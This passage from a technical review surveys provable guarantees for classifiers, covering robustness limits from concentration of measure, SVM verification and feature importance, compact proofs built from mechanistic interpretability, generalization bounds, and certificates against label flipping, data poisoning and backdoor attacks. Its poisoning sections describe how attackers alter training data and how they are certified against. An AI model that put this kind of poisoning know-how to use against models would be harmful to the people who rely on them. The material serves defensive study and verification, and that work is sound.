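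Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, avoid this problem by counting only altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Their proof works in any space where every set with at least half of the probability is within a short distance b of nearly every point. Suppose that the errors make up 1% of the space, and that every such set is within b of more than 99% of it. If at least half of the space were further than b from every error, that half would be within b of more than 99% of the space, and so of at least one error, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the space is within b of an error, and more than 99% is within 2b. On the sphere in 500 dimensions, b is about 0.104, the distance from the equator to a cap with 1% of the surface.

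The same argument applies when an attacker may replace a limited number of inputs. For images of 784 independent random pixels and an error rate of 1%, replacing 85 pixels is enough to cause an error in at least 99% of images. Like the theorem about the spheres, this result applies only to a classifier that already makes some errors. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes a similar distinction for linear classifiers and gives exact high-dimensional formulas for attacks that leave the true label unchanged.

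### The reply: real data are not spread out

The pixels of a photograph depend strongly on one another, and nearly every point in the cube looks like noise. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a tiny volume. This is because almost all of a region's volume in high dimensions lies near its surface. In a 784-dimensional ball of radius 1, only about 10⁻³⁶ of the volume is more than 0.1 from the surface, so a class whose inputs are mostly that far inside must fit into a minute part of the ball.

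If the two classes occupy sets at least 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists. It gives each set's label to every point within ε of that set. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so they meet this condition for any ε up to 0.15. They also have no volume, but a tiny volume alone would not guarantee a robust classifier, because both classes could occupy the same small region.

This does not contradict Shafahi and colleagues, because their bound guarantees nothing when U is very large. They discuss this exception and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed. They also prove that enlarging MNIST images by copying pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the images. In their view, the distribution of the data matters more than the number of inputs.

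Classifiers of handwritten digits do seem to have room for improvement. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of MNIST images, with an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average.

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which enough data would identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm from the broad class that uses only statistical averages of the data can find it. On the spheres, nearest-neighbour classification fails because a point on the outer sphere is typically closer to points on the inner sphere (1.64 away) than to others on its own (1.84 away). *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) instead derives features from the distances between training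 points and obtains a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same spheres from a modest amount of data.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined the dispute using photographs of seeds and food and AI-generated images. They estimated that the volume of each class shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose, which makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. These estimates are uncertain because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class. Even with the bound vacuous, attacks became easier at higher resolution. For the most robust food classifiers, the typical change per colour value needed to cause errors on 90% of images fell from 4.5 brightness levels at 64 × 64 pixels to 1.9 at 400 × 400.

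The L2 distance, which adds up the changes to all the values, rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Enlarging the images alone would have multiplied it by 6.25, to about 12, so the classifiers lost robustness relative to image size but not in absolute L2 distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the networks. They collected images that a CIFAR-10 network assigned to one class with over 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real images of a class varied in about 20. A region that extends in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. The search for images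 started from random noise, which already varies in every dimension, so the figure of 3,060 partly reflects the starting points. But finding such images from these starting points also means that the network's region for each class lies near random noise.

### Which results depend on the form of the classifier

The limits proved by Gilmer, Shafahi, Mahloujifar and their colleagues hold for every classifier, given their assumptions about the data. The proofs depend only on how a classifier divides the input space, so replacing a network with an SVM does not avoid these limits. Pal and colleagues' conditions for a robust classifier to exist are equally general.

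Fawzi and colleagues' limits apply only to linear and quadratic classifiers, and the count of flat pieces applies only to piecewise linear ones such as ReLU networks. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, uses concentration of measure to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. This result depends on the networks' structure and does not directly apply to trained networks.

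Certifying a particular classifier always requires some information about it, even if only its outputs on noisy inputs. For the spheres, proving that a classifier is perfect requires the 500 αᵢ, and the same proof works whether they come from a quadratic network or an SVM.

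## From explanation to proof: feature importance in an SVM, mechanism in a small transformer

The 500 numbers αᵢ used to prove that a quadratic classifier is perfect on the two spheres can also be used to explain it, because each one determines how far the boundary lies from the centre along one axis. A single analysis rarely provides both proof and explanation so directly, but researchers have tried to get both for SVMs that predict income or credit risk and for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers.

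### Importance as a by-product of a bound

Ranzato and Zanella's verifier SAVer bounds an SVM's score with an affine form

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ + aᵣεᵣ

where εᵢ stands for input i and εᵣ for the pooled errors. Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, take |aᵢ| as the importance of input i and call it abstract feature importance. (This is Abhinandan Pal, not the Pal who worked with Sulam and Vidal.) If the box contains every permitted input, the importances describe the whole SVM. If it surrounds one person's data, they describe the decision about that person. The calculation needs only the trained SVM, with no data set and no correct labels.

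One of the paper's examples is a linear SVM with the score 0.5x₁ − x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The affine form is 0.5ε₁ − ε₂, so the importances are 0.5 and 1, the absolute values of the weights. With the same support vectors and the kernel (x·y + 1)², the paper gives ε₁ − 2ε₂ + εᵣ, and x₂ is again twice as important as x₁. Multiplying out the squares shows that the score is exactly x₁ − 2x₂, so the importances are right and the pooled error term εᵣ comes entirely from the method.

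The bound on the score is a theorem, but the ranking of inputs is only an approximation because it leaves out the pooled error. This omission is not always harmless. For a degree-2 kernel, |aᵢ| is the size of the score's slope at the centre of the box, multiplied by half the box's width. If the kernel is (x·y)² and the box is centred on the origin, every slope at the centre is zero. All 500 inputs would then get zero importance, even in an SVM that uses all of them to separate the two spheres perfectly.

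### Proving that similar people get the same label

Individual fairness is the principle that people who are alike for the purpose of a decision should get the same decision. Pal and colleagues certify it for one person by proving that the SVM gives the same label throughout a region around that person's data. This is local robustness with a region chosen on social grounds. In one test, numerical inputs can change by up to 5% of their range. In another, only a sensitive attribute changes, either gender or, for one data set, race. A third test combines the two. Pal and colleagues define the combined test as allowing either kind of change, but their results fit only if both can happen at once. For a linear SVM and the 200 people in one test set, at most 36 people fail one or both of the separate tests, but 37 have counterexamples under the combined test.

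Categorical attributes need special treatment because an attribute with k possible values is usually encoded as k inputs, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. A box around these inputs also contains points that can't describe a real person, such as those with two values at once, none, or 0.4 of one and 0.8 of another. Pal and colleagues therefore track what each of these inputs contributes at 0 and at 1, and ignore everything in between. For the expression x² − 3x + 1, this gives the true values, 1 and −1, while intervals give everything from −2 to 2. With this change, SAVer could prove that gender makes no difference to a Gaussian SVM's income prediction for 97.9% of people, up from 42.4%.

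The experiments used three data sets: Adult (whether someone earns over $50,000 a year), Compas (whether an offender will reoffend) and German (whether someone is a good credit risk). After encoding, they have 103, 371 and 56 inputs respectively. The table gives the results of the combined test, where "proved" is the share of test individuals with a fairness proof and "at most" is the share for whom a search found no counterexample.

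| Data set | Kernel | Accuracy | Proved | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Linear | 84.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Adult | Gaussian | 83.8% | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| Adult | Polynomial, degree 3 | 83.9% | 0.03% | 89.5% |
| Compas | Linear | 64.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Compas | Gaussian | 64.5% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| Compas | Polynomial, degree 3 | 64.3% | 0.09% | 71.4% |
| German | Linear | 79.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
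| German | Gaussian | 79.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| German | Polynomial, degree 6 | 75.5% | 10.0% | 76.0% |

(For the Gaussian SVM on Adult, another table in the paper puts the proved share at 95.4%.)

For the linear SVMs, the two limits are equal, so the true share is known. For the polynomial SVM on Adult, the classifier could be fair to anywhere from almost nobody to nine people in ten. Factors other than the kernel also affect how much can be proved, because the Gaussian SVM did well on Adult but had no proofs at all on German. Pal and colleagues trained the Gaussian SVM for German with a much weaker penalty on large weights, which may have loosened its bounds.

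The importances help with the search for counterexamples. The signs of the aᵢ suggest which corner of the box is most likely to have the opposite label, and the program tries that corner. If that corner has the same label, the program can split the box along the most important input and try again. The figures in the table come from a search without splitting. A search that split down to boxes about a thousandth of the original size found substantially more counterexamples, so some of the upper limits are too high.

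A fairness proof, like any robustness proof, can hold for an SVM that refuses credit to everyone. Even if a proof shows that changing the recorded gender never changes the label, other inputs, such as occupation, may still act as a stand-in for gender.

### How the importances compare with other measures

The main alternative in the experiments was permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input across the data set and records how much accuracy falls. As an independent standard, Pal and colleagues sampled thousands of random points and counted how often changing a single numerical input changed the label. Within each set of importances, they then graded each input by how many standard deviations its importance was above or below the average, and measured the distance between the lists of grades.

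In a representative setting on the German dataset, abstract importance was 1.0 away from the standard for the linear SVM, 1.7 for the Gaussian and 4.5 for the polynomial. The corresponding distances for permutation importance were 3.2, 4.2 and 5.7. Abstract importance was closer to the standard than permutation importance in most settings for seven of the nine SVMs. On Compas, the two tied for the Gaussian SVM, and abstract importance did worse for the polynomial SVM. This last result fits the fairness table, where SAVer proved almost nothing about that SVM. Abstract importance took less than half a second in every case, while permutation importance took seven hours for the Gaussian SVM on Adult.

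The choice of standard favours abstract importance, because the standard also measures how easily an input changes the output. Permutation importance instead measures how much the SVM's accuracy depends on the input, which is often what a user wants to know.

LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one person. Its grades nearly matched the abstract ones for the Gaussian SVM on Adult but were far from them for the polynomial SVM on German. Oddly, for most of the SVMs, LIME agreed better with the importances for the whole input space than with those for the person's neighbourhood, perhaps because its samples spread too widely.

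### A transformer that finds the largest number

SAVer derives its explanation from a bound it would have computed anyway. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead started with the explanation. They worked out which algorithm a network's weights carry out, which is called mechanistic interpretability, and then used that account to shorten a proof.

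The researchers trained 151 small transformers from different random starting weights. Each one receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the correct answer is always known, so the property to prove is a network's accuracy over all of them. The average accuracy across the networks is 99.92%.

Each transformer has a single attention head, which gives the input numbers weights that add up to 1 and passes on the weighted average of their contributions. Gross and colleagues found that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size, with each number getting about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. The 40 therefore gets practically all the weight in the input 40, 12, 7, 3, but only about 53% in 40, 39, 39, 39. The head then copies, meaning that each number's contribution mostly raises that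 number's own score as the answer. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing its effect on the weights left the accuracy practically unchanged.

### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. It would be infeasible for inputs of 20 numbers, because there are 2¹²⁰ such inputs.

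A shorter proof uses the averaging. The network computes its answer at the last position, so the largest number and the last number both have special roles, while the others only add to the average. A mixture of those others can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them repeated, so the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power, and much of the arithmetic can be reused across cases. The proof assumes the worst about the order of the numbers, but this weakens the guarantee only slightly because order hardly affects the network's answer.

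A proof that needs less than cubic computation must use the mechanism the model learned. The model gives small numbers little weight, so the proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that each does as much damage as the worst of them. The table gives the average accuracy that each of four kinds of proof establishes.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
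| Brute force | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The averaging trick reduces the dependency problem, which also occurs in interval arithmetic. Suppose the proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising the two terms separately requires little computation but allows y to have a different value in each. If g depends mostly on y, moving its average over z into the first term leaves only a small remainder in the second, so minimising the new terms separately gives a result close to the true minimum.

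The computation gives a valid lower bound for any weights, so a mistaken account of the network can make the bound low but can't make the proof false. Gross and colleagues therefore grade an explanation by the length of its proof and the tightness of its bound. They also count the numbers that the explanation leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one score for each possible answer to each input. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter ones leave between 2¹² and 2¹³. Over 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the account more closely.

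It is less clear than the paper suggests how much of this is due to understanding. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But it relies mainly on the architecture, which is the same in every network of this design. Using the mechanism that training produced reduces the computation by a further factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. That is a poor trade-off with only 64 numbers. It would look better with GPT-2's vocabulary, where going from a cubic to a quadratic proof would reduce the computation by a factor of about 50,000.

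### Small errors without structure

The attention weights come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues found that the product's largest component is about 620 times the second largest, so replacing the product with that component alone works well. But computing the full product is one of the steps that take a lot of computation, so they also tried simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying. Each simplification leaves a small remainder. Without knowing how the remainders combine, the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination, and the resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the error itself, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

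For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a proof that has no information about the signs must allow for 100. SAVer's pooled error term has the same problem.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, better interpretability won't remove the obstacle in those cases, because there is no short explanation to find. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case, which would give up the guarantee that made the approach attractive.

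### Proofs from mechanism since then

The first transformers had no hidden layer of ReLU units. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers with 512 such units, trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 59. It found that the units together approximate an integral, with each unit supplying one rectangle under a curve. The exact integral is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where c is a candidate answer and k is a frequency the network has learned, so it is largest when c is the correct sum. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, which bounds the error in terms of the rectangles' widths, much as a Lipschitz constant is used to certify a radius. This bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Gaps between rectangles partly offset overlaps elsewhere, and Yip and colleagues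 knew of no computationally efficient way to account for that.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between explanations. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, and two explanations of how such networks do this had already been published. The new explanation describes an idealised network so symmetrical that checking one input is enough to establish its accuracy on all 14,400. The proof limits how far the real network's scores can stray from the ideal ones, and counts the real network as correct on an input if the ideal network's lead is larger than that limit. The proof ran in 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

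The proof established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but established nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks in that half turned out to work differently from the explanation, which Wu and colleagues noticed only after the proofs failed. A proof based on one of the earlier accounts gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the account, because turning an informal explanation into a bound involves choices that may be needlessly pessimistic.

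*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity, but people have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general method for turning any crosscoder into a bound on the model's loss. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers of a model with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method limits the error in each layer and carries it forward to the next.

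On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the recipe gave informative bounds for single layers but not for the whole model. The bounds grow looser with each layer, as Lipschitz bounds do in ordinary deep networks. Much of the error each layer adds arises where several features act on the same hidden unit, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. This raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but it also increased the reconstruction error by about a fifth.

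Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check the explanation itself. Their explanations are circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They feed the same input to a copy of the circuit and to the full network, and use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs. For image networks, circuits found by sampling could fail under tiny changes to the input. They also show that a circuit may not be the smallest possible even if removing any single part breaks it. In one example, a three-part circuit fails when any one part is removed but still works when two particular parts are removed together.

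*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a similar check to the auxiliary networks people use to read features from language models. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym was enough to change most of the 20 strongest features. The auxiliary networks also matched the model less well in later layers. Attacks confirmed this mismatch, so it was not just a result of loose bounds. Training with the verifier's bound cut the provable mismatch by about 90% in one layer, but only two or three of the 20 features were certain to remain. The instability comes partly from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of these small paraphrases.

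*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, surveys explanations that are themselves proofs. These explanations don't have to fix the values of particular inputs. For example, in a network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4, the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 guarantees the first class because the one hidden unit that favours the other class is then always off.

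### What a person can read in an SVM

When an SVM's inputs have names, people can interpret their weights or importances. A loan officer, for example, can see that a classifier relies on the length of a loan and ask whether it should. A single pixel's weight is harder to interpret, because copying pixels and dividing their weights among the copies makes each one less important to a linear SVM without changing any decision. A person can still view the 784 weights together as a picture, but comparing ten digits in pairs requires 45 such pictures, and a nonlinear SVM has no fixed weight for each pixel.

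Each support vector is a real image that anyone can recognise, but there are many of them. In the earlier Gaussian example, the two classes' totals were 50 and 49, so dropping just over 2% of the first total reverses the decision. No short list of images can explain a margin that thin. The transformers have an advantage here because their explanation, "give most weight to the largest number and copy it", is short enough for a person to keep in mind, and the proof used it.

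SAVer completed its proofs about digits without anyone examining a support vector. The only insight that clearly helped it was that each person has exactly one value for each category, which it used on the fairness data. This is a fact about the inputs, so it would help a neural network verifier just as much.

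## Proofs about training: unseen data and tampered data

SAVer and the network verifiers start from the weights of a trained classifier. A proof about training has to cover every classifier that the training algorithm would produce from some family of datasets. The family might contain every dataset that the same source could have supplied, or every dataset that an attacker could make by altering a few examples. The SVM's form helps more here than in most of the earlier cases, because a short list of conditions determines which SVM a dataset yields.

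### The conditions that a trained SVM satisfies

SVM training gives each example i a weight αᵢ between 0 and a limit C, which the user sets. A smaller C means a stronger penalty on ‖w‖. Most of the work below leaves out the offset b, so the score is f(x) = Σ αⱼyⱼk(xⱼ, x), and training minimises

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

This function is convex, and at its minimum every training example satisfies one of these conditions:

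- αᵢ = 0 and yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1
- 0 < αᵢ < C and yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1
- αᵢ = C and yᵢf(xᵢ) ≤ 1

Conversely, any weights that satisfy the conditions are optimal, and all optimal weights give the same score function. Suppose we train an SVM with a linear kernel and C = 10 on two examples of class +1, each with a single input, x = 1 and x = 3. The weights 1 and 0 give f(x) = x, so the examples score 1 and 3. Both conditions hold, so f is the trained SVM's score function, and we found it without running a training algorithm.

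Nothing similar works for a neural network. Its final weights depend on the random starting weights, the order of the examples and when training stops. A zero gradient doesn't identify the final weights either, since many sets of weights have a zero gradient and training often stops before reaching any of them.

### Unseen data: counting support vectors

If we remove a training example with weight zero and retrain, the SVM stays the same, because the other weights still satisfy the conditions. It still labels the removed example correctly, because that example's score was at least 1 on the right side. So only a support vector can be misclassified when it is left out.

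Each left-out example is new to the SVM trained on the others. Averaged over random training sets of m examples, this gives

expected error ≤ expected number of support vectors / m

where the error is that of an SVM trained on m − 1 examples. Cortes and Vapnik gave this bound when they introduced the SVM. If training on 10,000 examples leaves 300 support vectors on average, the expected error is at most 3%.

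Vapnik also derived a bound from the margin. Suppose a hyperplane through the origin separates the examples with margin ρ, and no input is longer than R. A support vector left out of training can be misclassified only if its weight is at least 1/R². The weights add up to 1/ρ², so at most R²/ρ² examples can have a weight that large. The expected error is therefore at most the average of R²/ρ², divided by m. With R = 1, ρ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 4%.

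This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, so it also holds in a kernel's larger space. With a Gaussian kernel, R is always 1, but the margin can be tiny. In the earlier example, the kernel is so narrow that each image is similar only to itself. Every image is then a support vector and 1/ρ² is roughly the number of images, so both bounds allow an error of 100%.

### Networks that can memorise their training data

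Classical bounds for other classifiers rely on measures such as the VC dimension, which describes how many examples a class of functions can fit however they are labelled. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed why such bounds fail for neural networks. They gave the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 random labels, and standard networks still learned every label. On new images, such a network can only guess, so it is wrong 90% of the time. A bound that depends only on what a network can fit must hold in this case too, so it can't guarantee a lower error rate when the labels are genuine. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds for deep networks are often vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing useful, largely because the networks have so many parameters.

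A Gaussian SVM can also memorise random labels, but it typically needs more support vectors and a larger ‖w‖ to do so, so both SVM bounds rise. These bounds depend on the solution that training found, and networks needed a bound with the same property.

One such bound depends on how far the trained model can be compressed. If K bits are enough to describe it, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error exceeds its training error by at most

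√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

A model chosen before seeing the data is very unlikely to do much better on m random examples than it does in general. At most 2^K models have a K-bit description, so the chance that at least one of them does much better is at most 2^K times as high. With 50,000 examples, K = 1,000 and an allowed failure probability of δ = 0.05, the gap between accuracy on the examples and accuracy in general is at most about 8 percentage points. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the same bound is about 1,500 percentage points, which is useless.

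In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained one of the first useful bounds on error on unseen data, for small networks that classified handwritten digits. They added random noise to the weights, so that only their rough values mattered.

Such bounds are harder to prove for language models because the tokens of a text depend on each other. Earlier researchers therefore counted whole documents as examples. But language models have hundreds of times more parameters than their training data has documents, so a useful bound requires compressing the model so much that it performs badly. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) count tokens instead in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter, stored at three bits per parameter, they estimate that the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 above the training loss, which is about 2.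 Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative but loose. It tightens as the model and its training data grow together. However, the bound covers only fresh draws of each next token after the same training text, not new documents.

The latest bounds concern fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model with four billion parameters on problems whose answers a program can check. Only the change made by fine-tuning has to be compressed, since the original model does not depend on those problems. The researchers fine-tuned a "teacher" in the usual way, then trained a "student" to imitate it using far fewer adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

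The training sets contained between about 440,000 and 2.5 million problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the original model's and within 6% to 11% of the student's measured accuracy. The theorem assumes that the original model was fixed before anyone drew the training problems. This assumption may fail for competition questions, which could already have been in the original model's training data.

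A fresh test set is a simpler way to certify one particular classifier than a bound based on the training data, and it gives a tighter result. If 4,096 examples play no part in training, the true error on unseen data exceeds the error measured on them by at most 1.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This holds for an SVM and for a neural network of any size. Training-data bounds are more useful for explaining why training works, or when there are too few examples to set some aside.

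All these guarantees limit the average error on inputs from the same source as the training data, but none certifies any individual input. On the two spheres, the flawed quadratic classifier had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which would satisfy any of these bounds, yet a small change to a typical input was enough to cause an error.

### Replacing the training problem with its conditions

An attacker who can alter the training data may not need to alter much of it. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which one wrong label lowered a network's accuracy by more than 17%. It also cites earlier research showing that $60 would have been enough to tamper with several widely used datasets collected from the web.

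A poisoning certificate for a test input t proves that no permitted change to the training data alters the prediction for t. The problem has two levels. The attacker picks a dataset to try to push the score at t across zero, and training turns that dataset into the classifier that produces the score. Retraining on every permitted dataset is possible only when there are few of them.

Two certificates from the same research group avoid the retraining. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* introduces QPCert, which covers small changes to the features of training examples. QPCert can also cover backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also changes the test input. LabelCert, by Sabanayagam and colleagues, covers flipped training labels.

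Both first replace the step of training an SVM on the altered data with the optimality conditions for that training. An optimiser can then search over the altered data and the weights α together, as unknowns in a single problem. Because SVM training is convex, the weights that satisfy the conditions are exactly those that training could return.

The conditions offer alternatives, which the certificates express with variables that can only be 0 or 1. For each training example i, one such variable sᵢ appears in the inequalities

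αᵢ ≤ C(1 − sᵢ) and yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1 ≤ Msᵢ

where M is a large constant. If sᵢ = 1, the weight must be zero and the example may score above 1. If sᵢ = 0, the weight is free but the example can't score above 1. A second variable does the same for the limit C. Verifiers can encode the on and off states of a ReLU unit in the same way. If M is too small, it excludes genuine solutions and the certificate may be false. Finding a safe value is very hard for two-level problems in general, but here no weight can exceed C, which makes it easy to compute one.

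The remaining obstacle is that some unknowns are multiplied together, which a linear program doesn't allow. In LabelCert, the products involve a label, which can only be +1 or −1. A few linear inequalities can therefore force the product of a label and a weight α to equal α when the label is +1 and −α when it is −1. This makes LabelCert exact, so if it can't certify a prediction, some permitted set of label flips changes that prediction.

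QPCert's certificates are valid, but the method is inexact and may fail to certify a prediction that no attack could change. When the attacker changes features, the kernel values change, so each product in the equations combines a weight and a kernel value that can both vary continuously. QPCert computes a range for every kernel value and requires only that each product lie in the corresponding range. If a weight is 0.5 and a kernel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their product may be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. The optimiser can then use 0.4 for that kernel value in one equation and 0.6 in another, which is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic again.

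Both cases give a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the original class of t is +1 and the lowest possible score at t is still positive, the prediction is safe. The running time depends mainly on the number of 0-or-1 variables. QPCert has two per labelled example and LabelCert has three. The number of features hardly matters because the features enter only through the kernel. The main obstacle is therefore the number of training examples, whereas for certificates about changed inputs it was often the number of inputs.

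### The neural tangent kernel

So far, this is a method for SVMs. To apply it to neural networks, both papers use a kernel that describes how a network learns. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to its weights. It has one entry per weight and shows how the output would respond if that weight changed. The neural tangent kernel is

k(x, x′) = the average of ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) over random starting weights

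Suppose that a small training step raises the output at x′. The output at x then changes in proportion to ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), so the kernel measures how much training on one input affects the answer for another. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no offsets and the usual scaling. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of φ radians, its kernel is

(2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ) / π

This equals 2 for identical inputs, about 0.32 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.

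As the hidden layers get wider, each weight changes less during training, and the gradients ∇f(x) barely change. In the limit of infinite width, the network is a linear function of its weights, with ∇f(x) as its features. If training uses the hinge loss and penalises the squared weights of the output layer, the trained network is exactly an SVM with the neural tangent kernel, so the SVM's certificates apply to it too.

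### Twenty labels

The experiments mostly use graphs, such as a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, where few papers have labels. A graph neural network classifies each paper from its own text and the papers linked to it. In one dataset, Cora-MLb, 20 papers have labels and 1,215 do not. The other datasets used for QPCert have between 10 and 40 labelled examples per class.

QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly change all the labelled papers. Graph networks had higher certified accuracy than a plain network that ignores the links. Attacks on synthetic graphs showed that the bounds were tight for small changes and looser for large ones.

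LabelCert's results on Cora-MLb vary widely with the network's design. If the attacker may flip one of the 20 labels, the best graph network has a certified accuracy of 79.1%, another has 52.8% and the plain network has 22.7%. With four flips, none of the networks' predictions are safe.

These figures are for an attacker who can choose different flips for each test paper, but in practice the attacker has to choose one set of flips for all of them. LabelCert also handles this case by counting how many predictions one set of flips can change. For a standard graph network and 50 test papers, on average at least 86.4% of predictions stay the same after one flip, 55.6% after two and 46.8% after three. More than 40% stay the same after four flips, although each prediction can be changed by some set of four chosen for it alone.

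Sabanayagam and colleagues consider it infeasible to try every combination of more than one or two label flips. That seems too pessimistic for the smallest datasets. With 20 examples and two classes, there are only about a million possible labelings, and an SVM should train on each in about a millisecond. For a single flip, one could retrain an ordinary network 20 times from the same starting weights, which would give an exact answer for that network and not just for an infinitely wide one. The mixed-integer program is more useful when there are more labels or classes, but it becomes impractical at a few hundred training examples.

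### When every training example has the same weight

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, remove this limit by choosing a very small C. For each training example, add up the absolute kernel values between it and all the training examples. If C times the largest of these sums is at most 1, no training example can score above 1, whatever the labels are. Setting every weight to C therefore satisfies the third optimality condition for every possible labelling. Flipping labels no longer changes the weights, and the prediction at t is simply the sign of

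Σ yᵢk(xᵢ, t)

Each training example contributes a vote, and flipping its label reverses the vote. The attacker does best by flipping the largest favourable votes first. If the votes are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3, the total is 12. Flipping the 5 leaves 2, and flipping the 4 as well leaves −6, so the prediction is safe against one flip but not against two. Sorting even 50,000 votes takes almost no time.

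On CIFAR-10, this method still certified some correct predictions against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. Accuracy without an attack remained competitive, although a larger C may give a better classifier. An SVM trained for this method can be easy to certify against tampering, but every training example is a support vector, so the leave-one-out bound guarantees nothing about its errors on new data.

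In effect, the CIFAR-10 certificate covers a linear classifier on top of a fixed network, a narrower result about neural networks than the paper's title suggests. The infinitely wide network in that experiment has one hidden layer and no ReLU or other nonlinear function, so it computes a linear function, and its kernel is essentially the dot product. Its inputs are features that another network learned without labels, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot change them. The MNIST experiments use a one-layer convolutional network, also on features learned without labels.

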